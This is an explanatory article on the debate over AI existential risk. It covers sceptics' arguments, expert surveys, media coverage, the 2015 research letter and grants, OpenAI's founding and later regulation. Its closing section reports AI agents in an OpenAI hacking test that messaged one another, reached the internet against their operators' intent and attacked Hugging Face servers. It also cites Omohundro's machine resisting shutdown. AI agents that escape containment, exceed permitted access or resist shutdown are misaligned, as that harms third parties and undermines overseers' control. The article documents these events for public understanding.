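*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a war game with players representing the United States, China and their neighbours. It found that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation nobody had intended. One game can't show how often that would happen. A series of games in which the organisers randomly assigned some teams a compulsory pause before their machines could fire back would give a much better idea, and would also show how many battles teams lost because of the pause.

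## The case that the warnings were premature

After Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about AI in 2014, several people who built AI systems replied that the public was worrying about the wrong thing, or far too early. They argued that nothing in their laboratories was turning into a dangerous machine and that frightening talk was itself harmful, though they rarely claimed that such a machine was impossible.

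### Intelligence and autonomy

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute thought the warnings rested on a mistaken picture of AI. His essay, reprinted in part in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), said that the popular picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". People have both, so they expect machines to have both too, but a program can be very good at a task and have no purposes of its own. Expecting AI to start doing what it wants, he wrote, is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. In a 2017 lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, he called AlphaGo a fancy calculator that didn't even know it had won.

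Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made a similar case in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He thought the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot. It comes out on schedule, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors stop detecting dirt, but it does not know that people or houses exist. Deep learning, which trains large networks on many examples, had taught machines to recognise a cat in a picture, but Brooks saw nothing in it that would give a machine an intention.

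In *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers, added that companies have little reason to build a self-driving car that has opinions and might ask for a raise, because nobody wants to buy one.

All three described the machines of the time accurately. But Omohundro's chess machine also has no wishes of its own, and it resists being unplugged only so that it can do what its makers asked. A machine that doesn't choose its own tasks can still carry out the wrong one if somebody gives it that task. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the concern was that extinction would be a side effect, and that a machine need not "wake up" first.

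Etzioni's distinction is still useful, because it shows that autonomy is something designers decide to grant. They could build a very capable program that only answers questions, and people would have much less to fear from it. His argument therefore depends on designers holding back. Naam was probably right that customers don't want a car with opinions, but they might well pay for a program that books their travel or trades their shares without asking permission each time. (Companies were selling such programs within a decade.)

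### Whether it was too early to study the danger

Andrew Ng had founded Google's deep-learning project and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day die of pollution in a crowded colony there, but he thought it was pointless to work on the problem before anyone had landed.

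Ng observed that the best translation programs had read more matching English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work differently and that human-level AI would need new ideas. He guessed that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. But he also wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* that nobody could predict when the next breakthrough would come, which is hard to reconcile with such a long estimate.

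Brooks expected malevolent AI to take centuries, and thought we would be spectacularly lucky to have a machine with the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. He pointed out that aircraft had flown for more than a century before engineers could land one on a branch as birds do, which took new mathematics as well as faster computers. He also cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else and that many forecasts put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing, which would make his own forecast a guess too.

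Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, doubted that more computing power would produce an intelligence explosion, because in many problems the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of *n* yes-or-no choices, so a program that has to check them all can handle only about 20 more choices on a computer a million times faster, the gain on which Joy had based his forecasts. This is a serious objection to the view that capability will rise in step with computing power, but less so if machines find shortcuts, as AlphaGo did in a game with far too many positions to check.

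Another objection was that safety research would be useless without a machine to study. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote Michael Littman of Brown University, who compared such research to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They reply that researchers have published a good deal on AI safety. But the number of papers doesn't show that any of them will help. Selman offered a better reason to start. Developers often give programs broad goals, and research on preventing programs from reaching those goals in unexpected ways would be useful for a mortgage company's software as well as for a superintelligence.

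Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote Stuart Russell's answer to Ng's comparison. Russell argues that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there.

The best reply is that the right time to start depends on how long the work would take. If safety research takes *S* years and the dangerous machine arrives in *T* years, the research has to begin within *T* − *S* years. With *T* at 50 and *S* at 30, it can wait for 20 years. But nobody knew *T*, and even a 10 per cent chance that it was under ten years would justify putting some people to work immediately. The World Economic Forum article predicted human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but still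 argued for starting early because it estimated that the research and coordination would take several decades.

That estimate was also a guess. But Selman thought "a few people" should try to define the problem, and in 2015 hardly more than a few were working on it. The two sides differed much more in what they told the public than in what they wanted researchers to do.

### What AI researchers believed

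Both sides cited AI researchers in their support. Naam's article quoted Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng against Musk, Hawking and Gates. In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander answered with a list of eminent AI researchers who had taken superintelligence seriously. It included Alan Turing and I. J. Good from earlier generations, as well as Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on machines that learn by trial and error.

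Alexander's list refuted the claim that only outsiders were concerned. It can't show how many insiders were concerned, because he chose people for their striking statements. Krakovna (2015) reports in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* that Alexander also accepted statements that a great leap in machine intelligence was near, whether or not the speaker feared it. He included Moravec, who looked forward to robots succeeding humanity.

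He also found that the two camps disagreed little about policy. Neither wanted to ban AI research, and both thought a few capable people should begin studying the risk. LeCun, whom journalists often quoted as a sceptic, had said that people should design precautions even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant. Horvitz had said that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small.

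Surveys are better evidence of how common a view is. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). In March 2016, Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field; AI Impacts gives the details in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In May 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues began surveying everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

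| Survey | Replies | Asked about | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 of 549 (31%) | When machines will do most jobs as well as a typical person, and whether the long-run effect will be good or bad | Even chance by 2040 to 2050; about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
| Etzioni | 80 of 193 (41%) | When superintelligence will arrive | Within 10 years, 0%; 10 to 25 years, 7.5%; more than 25 years, 67.5%; never, 25% |
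| Grace and colleagues | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | When machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and how good or bad the result will be | Even chance within 45 years; median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |

Etzioni reported his poll in MIT Technology Review under a subtitle saying that few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and 92.5 per cent of the answers fell into that category.

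Etzioni's poll asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be a threat. Someone who answered "in 40 years" might have expected it to be wonderful or fatal. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had a counterexample in Russell himself, who had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni was using that answer as evidence against a danger Russell had spent years describing. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore any catastrophic effect of climate change that is more than 25 years off. They pointed out that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

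They added that Bostrom had asked his respondents about danger. One group he surveyed was the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Bostrom had also written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not explain how a question about dates could measure danger. His poll is still evidence against the view, which Barrat held, that superintelligence might be close.

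The headline figure of one in three in Bostrom's survey depends heavily on who was asked. Of the 170 people who replied, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, which tend to attract people who take it seriously. On average, that group gave a 24 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 8 per cent among the most-cited researchers. In the invitation, Müller and Bostrom also told recipients that the results would be used in Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose full title included the word "Dangers". They urged people to reply even if they thought the exercise futile, but the title may have put sceptics off.

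Grace and colleagues avoided much of this by not mentioning the survey's topic in their invitation, and the people who replied closely resembled a sample of those who didn't in seniority, citations and country of origin. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them, so most thought an intelligence explosion improbable. But 48 per cent wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority, and only 12 per cent wanted a lower one.

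The respondents' forecasts of dates are much less reliable. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better than humans within 45 years. Those asked instead about the automation of every occupation, which should come at about the same time, gave even odds of it within 122 years. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines that do every task better 44 years earlier than those who had studied in North America. Opinions that shift this much with the wording can't support a claim that the danger is 20 or 50 years away.

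The 5 per cent figure may also depend on the wording. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, objected that a later survey in the series promoted the idea of an existential threat by asking about extinction. The 2016 survey also gave extinction as an example. People who have to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes may give a little to the worst one just because it is on the list. The median also does not show how widely experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent and LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

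### Zuckerberg and Musk

On 23 July 2017, eight days after Musk addressed the governors, Mark Zuckerberg took questions in a live video. He said he didn't understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios, and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". He expected AI to diagnose diseases and prevent car crashes, and thought that anyone arguing against it was arguing against safer cars and better medicine.

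Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". The reply did not address Zuckerberg's argument, which had merit. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and a rule that delayed a safe self-driving car would lead to deaths the car could have prevented.

Dafoe and Russell had already answered a version of this argument from Etzioni. They wrote that engineers who study how a nuclear power station might melt down are not forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity. Zuckerberg's objection applies only to measures that would hold back useful products. An agency that studied the most advanced systems would not delay a program for reading X-rays, although a badly drafted law might.

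Musk soon explained that he wanted something fairly mild. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him telling investors in early August that he wanted the government to study AI before making rules, as he had told the governors. He added that he did not want to stop AI's development and thought it had great benefits. Zuckerberg could have accepted most of that. But Musk had also talked to the governors about robots killing people in the street, so he was partly to blame if people thought he wanted more.

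### Whether the press inflated the danger

Some technology journalists blamed their own profession for the alarm about AI. In January 2015 about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute then published an open letter on how to make AI robust and beneficial. Erik Sofge complained in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that CNET and BBC News had turned the mild letter into a call to protect mankind from machines. Instead of quoting anyone who worked on the letter, both outlets had used old remarks by Musk and Hawking.

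Selman, who contributed to the letter, told Sofge that it was meant to calm people and draw attention to nearer problems. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

Sofge was right about the headlines, but he played down the concern about AI too much. He wrote that researchers extremely concerned about superintelligence were in the extreme minority. That may be true, but he offered no count, and moderate concern turned out to be common when Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers the following year. Soon after the article appeared, Musk promised $10 million for the institute to distribute for research on keeping AI beneficial. Sofge added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

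Reporters relied on celebrities, which made the danger sound more certain than it was. This reliance also made the concern look like an outsiders' obsession, because readers who saw only Musk and Hawking could not tell that Russell or Legg agreed with part of it.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Ng wrote that fear of evil robots was already leading policymakers to waste resources on "a phantom". According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he also said that people were using the hype to whitewash a more serious problem, job losses. Etzioni had told a Seattle audience in 2016 that the image of evil AI distracted people from unemployment and autonomous weapons, GeekWire reported. After ChatGPT appeared, the argument that such fears distract from other problems became one of the most common objections to any discussion of extinction.

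Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested one part of the claim, that people who hear about extinction will care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style, so that the groups would differ only in the content they read. All participants then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

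In the first experiment, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas a distraction effect would have lowered them.

The second experiment gave the strongest support for the distraction claim. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect again in a third experiment with 4,800 people. This time the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. Participants in every group of that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

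This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and it has almost no bearing on Ng's complaint, which concerned policymakers. Although people can worry about two things at once, a legislature has limited time, and working on one bill leaves less of it for others. Hoes was cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

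In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues considered another version of the argument, in which talk of extinction feeds hype and draws money into AI. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that warnings had caused the increase, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. One of the paper's authors worked for the Future of Life Institute, so it isn't a neutral source, but the critics claimed a causal link and had not demonstrated it.

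The evidence better supports a more modest criticism, that warnings about extinction were a poor way to win public support for regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that the public becomes more concerned when it hears about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think warnings about extinction have not mobilised people for long. If they are right, those warnings also did little to crowd out other concerns.

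### Schmidt's change of mind

Eric Schmidt argued both sides within five years. At a technology conference in Paris in May 2018, he said that Musk was "exactly wrong" about AI and did not understand how much it would benefit people by making them smarter. He acknowledged that people might misuse it, but asked whether anyone would have refused to invent the telephone because evil people might use one. He thought society should build the telephone and police its misuse. Schmidt had stepped down as executive chairman of Google's parent company months earlier and still sat on its board, which gave him an interest in defending the technology.

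In May 2023 he told a meeting of chief executives in London that his concern about AI was "existential". He expected that AI systems would reasonably soon be able to find unknown software flaws that attackers could exploit, or discover new kinds of biology. He admitted that this was still fiction but thought it was likely to come true. He wanted governments and companies to be ready to keep such systems away from evil people.

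Schmidt was using "existential" loosely, to mean that a great many people would be harmed or killed, which falls short of extinction. He was still talking about misuse, as he had been in 2018, but he had changed his mind about how much damage one misuse could do. Society survives a robbery planned by telephone, and the police can catch the criminal, but they can't undo an epidemic. His reasons in May 2023 were closer to Joy's fear of a biologist with a grudge than to Musk's demon, though he reached Musk's conclusion that waiting for the first disaster would be a mistake.

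He did not immediately accept Musk's remedy. That same month he said on American television that he would rather have the companies set reasonable limits themselves, because nobody in government could get it right. By November he was warning that the companies' safeguards weren't enough, and that the danger would come when computers began to make their own decisions, a fear much closer to the one he had dismissed in Paris.

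## What the warnings changed

Sceptics and people who warned about AI had agreed that at least a few people should study its risks, and in January 2015 many from both camps signed an open letter asking for such research. Etzioni and LeCun signed it alongside Musk, Wozniak and Hawking. The funding that followed is the best-documented effect of any warning in these years, because the donors published the recipients and amounts. Effects on law, news coverage and public opinion are much harder to trace, because AI was improving at the same time and would have attracted attention anyway.

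### The 2015 letter and Musk's $10 million

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mild. The signatories recommended research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, or ask for new laws. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. More than 11,000 people have now signed.

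Within days Musk promised the institute $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. The institute also says the researchers' agreement moved him to give. But Musk had been warning about AI for months, so the letter may have affected when he gave and to whom more than whether he gave.

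In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, says Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million, and that it contributed $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's donation for later.

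| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, for a centre run by Oxford and Cambridge | $1,500,000 | Research on AI policy |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | Meetings on controlling autonomous machines |
| Heather Roff | $136,000 | Keeping AI weapons under "meaningful human control" |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice University | $69,000 | A conference on AI and the future of work |
| AI Impacts | $49,310 | A year's work by a part-time researcher |

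The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* gives the size of the grant for studying weapons, and Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, gives the size of the smallest grant. Other grants went to computer scientists. Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led a project on how a machine could learn what people want. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on robots that explain their decisions, three years before Kissinger published his concerns about machines that could not explain theirs.

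These sums were large for work on AI risk, though small by the standards of computer science. Spread over three years, the round came to about $2.4 million a year, slightly more than the combined annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that a £1 million grant, shared with Cambridge, would allow Bostrom's institute to become the world's largest working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines.

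At least one result is easy to trace. The grant to AI Impacts paid for work from September 2015 to September 2016, and in May 2016 Katja Grace, who ran it, began the survey of machine-learning researchers that both sides later cited. It's harder to say whether the technical projects made AI safer. Open Philanthropy thought the greatest risk was that the research would not be useful, and thought it fairly likely that some projects would have found money elsewhere.

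Open Philanthropy also noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly for that reason. The under-representation of deep learning looks more serious now than it did in 2015, because GPT-3 and its successors all use it.

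### The founding of OpenAI

On 11 December 2015 Musk, Altman and several AI researchers announced OpenAI. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) lists the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among the backers and reports that the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years. The founders also wrote that it was hard to predict how much AI could "damage society if built or used incorrectly".

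The announcement gave two main reasons for the new organisation (OpenAI, 2015). As a non-profit, it would let its researchers concentrate on benefiting humanity without having to earn a return. The founders also wanted many people to have AI. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprints their statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quotes the same words from OpenAI's website. The website's current version omits "safely".

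Altman had privately given Musk another reason in a May 2015 email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman had published his two blog posts about the danger only a few months before the email, so the link between the warnings and OpenAI's founding comes from one of the founders himself. Ambition presumably also played a part.

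### Whether the warnings speeded AI up

Critics of OpenAI think a warning about AI led to one more company racing to build it. Someone who believes AI could overpower humanity may conclude that the safest course is to build it before less careful people do. If several groups reason this way, each must worry about competitors and has less time for precautions.

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Scott Alexander objected that if advanced AI is dangerous, giving it to everyone includes giving it to careless and malicious people. Bostrom argued in 2017 that sharing research openly would probably speed up AI development and tighten the race between developers, making it harder for the leader to pause. Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's launch had wrecked a new spirit of cooperation between AI developers. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate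 AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but as a co-founder he is well placed to know why OpenAI began.

OpenAI's next steps fit the critics' account. It decided that donations would not be enough, and in 2019 it said it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and AI supercomputers. It created a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to announce its own chatbot.

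Even the safety research had commercial uses. Christiano joined OpenAI after his 2015 grant and worked with colleagues there and at DeepMind on a way to train a program using people's judgements. People compared two of the program's attempts and chose the better one. The researchers meant this as a step towards machines that do what people want. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a program that continued text into one that followed instructions, which made ChatGPT better behaved and much easier to sell.

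Nobody can say how much OpenAI sped up the development of AI. Researchers at Google published the network design behind the GPT programs in 2017, and Google had capable chatbots in its laboratories before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI probably brought such programs to the public sooner than Google would have, but other companies might have done so a year or two later. The earlier start also gave safety researchers real systems to study, which sceptics such as Littman had said they lacked. The critics are right that the founders' fear of AI led them to build it, but whether this put the world in more danger depends on what would have happened without them.

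### From Musk's request to the laws of 2026

Musk had asked the governors in July 2017 for an agency that would first learn what AI companies were doing and then make rules. Neither Congress nor any state created one before GPT-4. In December 2017 members of both houses introduced a bill to set up a federal advisory committee on AI. The committee would have met part of his request, but the bill did not pass. Congress created the national security commission in 2018, but not to regulate companies.

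The White House mostly avoided binding rules on AI. In November 2020 the Trump administration told federal agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back AI. The Biden administration published a nonbinding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and in January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology released a voluntary guide for companies on managing AI's risks.

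Regulators issued binding rules for particular products. For example, in June 2021 the federal road-safety agency ordered carmakers, including Tesla, to report crashes involving self-driving or advanced driver-assistance software. The agency acted only after a series of crashes, a pattern Musk had described to the governors as usual for regulators.

Among official documents from this period, a California resolution has the clearest connection to the warners. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where participants drew up 23 principles for AI, including one on planning for catastrophic or existential risks. Musk and Hawking endorsed the principles, and in 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution that supported the principles by name but required no action.

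In October 2023, after GPT-4's release, Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. The order resembled Musk's idea of learning about AI before regulating it, but it is hard to credit to any one warning. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

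| Where | What it requires | Binding? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks | Yes | These duties began in August 2025; those for high-risk uses, such as hiring, begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
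| New York | Similar duties for large developers | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board | No | Six companies signed on 29 September 2026 |

The European Commission proposed its law in April 2021. The draft dealt mainly with uses such as hiring, lending and policing, which were closer to Toby Walsh's concerns than to Musk's. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for rules on such models since 2021, so an organisation that Musk's money had helped to build had some part in the debate. But ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, and it would be hard to show that the institute had more influence than the chatbot did.

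The California law comes closest to addressing the old fear of losing control, because the catastrophes it covers include an AI system evading its developer's control. Musk publicly supported a stricter California bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. By the time Newsom signed the milder law in September 2025, many leading AI researchers had issued their own warnings, so legislators did not need to rely on Musk's.

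Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI support the White House accord, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company can sign it and drop its promises when a rival pulls ahead, so the accord does little about the competitive pressure Musk described to the governors.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied how The New York Times covered AI from 1986 to 2016. They searched more than three million articles and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph and marked how optimistic it was and which hopes or fears it expressed. Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher who had doubted that AI presented great risks.

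Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. This fear was mentioned only 231 times in 30 years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers noticed it. When they checked this method on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. But Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 showed a similar trend, which makes it less likely that the rise was peculiar to one newspaper.

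Total coverage began to rise sharply in late 2009, so neither Barrat's 2013 book nor Musk's best-known remarks, which date from 2014, can have started the rise. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but they note that the rise followed progress in deep learning and a front-page story about the panel of researchers that Horvitz had convened. The panel is further evidence that specialists had raised the subject of control before the celebrities did.

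Warnings by celebrities affected what journalists wrote later. One article from 2015 in the collection explains the dangers of AI by describing what worried "Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking". *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews several other studies that found a large increase in coverage beginning around 2014 to 2016. In one of them, about 40 per cent of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in the final year. The increase began around the time of the warnings by Musk, Hawking and Gates, but AlphaGo's victory and a rush of new products came at about the same time, and counting articles can't separate their effects.

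### Musk in the British press

British newspapers gave warnings much less room than complaints about alarmist journalism would suggest. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, examined eight months of reporting by six British news outlets. According to the institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and other company initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government.

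Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles, a large share for someone who did not do AI research. The figure includes any mention of him, and he also ran a company that was trying to build self-driving cars, so it measures his prominence rather than how often readers saw his warnings. Brennen and Nielsen were more troubled by journalists who repeated companies' claims that AI would solve public problems, often without mentioning that anyone disagreed.

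Ryazanov and colleagues compared 5,846 articles that 18 popular English-language news sites published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Attention to AI rose tenfold after the release, and writers connected AI with danger more often. The later period also included the open letter of March 2023 and Hinton's warnings, and the researchers do not claim to have established what caused the change.

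Famous outsiders did not lead the debate everywhere. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. From 2022 the writers put more emphasis on near-term risks, which suggests that talk of extinction had not driven out other concerns. The results are preliminary, and 74 articles is a small number for 24 years.

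### Public opinion

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI in June 2018 and published the results in January 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Of those surveyed, 41 per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. When asked about machines that could do almost every economically important task better than a typical person, 34 per cent expected the result to be harmful, including 12 per cent who thought it would be extremely bad and might lead to human extinction. Another 26 per cent expected it to be good.

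The median respondent also gave a 54 per cent chance that such machines would exist by 2028, while the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed two years earlier expected them to take decades. Americans may have got the impression that the machines were close from Musk, but they could as easily have got it from films or advertisements for smart speakers, and a single survey can't show which.

On regulation, 82 per cent agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Gallup asked a similar question in spring 2025, in a poll conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded after his commission finished its work. In that poll, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The percentages are almost the same, but the second result is stronger because Gallup's respondents had to accept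 slower development. The public therefore already favoured caution in 2018, which left little room for the warnings of 2023 to increase support.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of the earlier warnings on public opinion or on law. To do so, researchers would have needed to survey people just before and just after a speech such as Musk's to the governors, and compare those who had heard about it with similar people who had not. Hoes and Gilardi came closest with experiments on headlines about extinction, but they ran these in 2024, measured only immediate effects, and did not test whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from a famous person. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on millions of articles and posts and on interviews with 57 AI professionals. It describes the argument over whether to slow AI down as one of three central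 debates, but was not designed to measure how much any one person's warnings contributed to that debate.

The timing of changes in public opinion gives some indication of the warnings' effect. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In November 2021, after seven years of warnings from Musk, 37 per cent said it did. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 38 per cent. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and was 50 per cent in June 2025. The rise came when millions of people were trying chatbots and AI researchers were beginning to say in public much of what Barrat had written ten years before.

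## The disputed points tested against later evidence

Events since 2023 are a better test of what the warners and the sceptics said than public concern about AI, which doesn't show that the warnings were right. The most important event involved AI agents, which are programs that take actions, such as running code, as well as writing text. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's computers, although nobody had told them to.

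### Whether AI systems act against their operators' wishes

Oren Etzioni thought AI had no more will of its own than a calculator, but Steve Omohundro thought a machine without a will could still cause trouble while pursuing almost any goal. Neither could point to a program that made plans about the real world, so the argument stayed theoretical for years.

OpenAI's agents did make such plans. To test how well some of its models could break into software, the company gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a description of a weakness in a program and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI left off safeguards that it applies to its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work alone and without the internet.

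Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and later a way onto the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report,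 copied four private collections of code.

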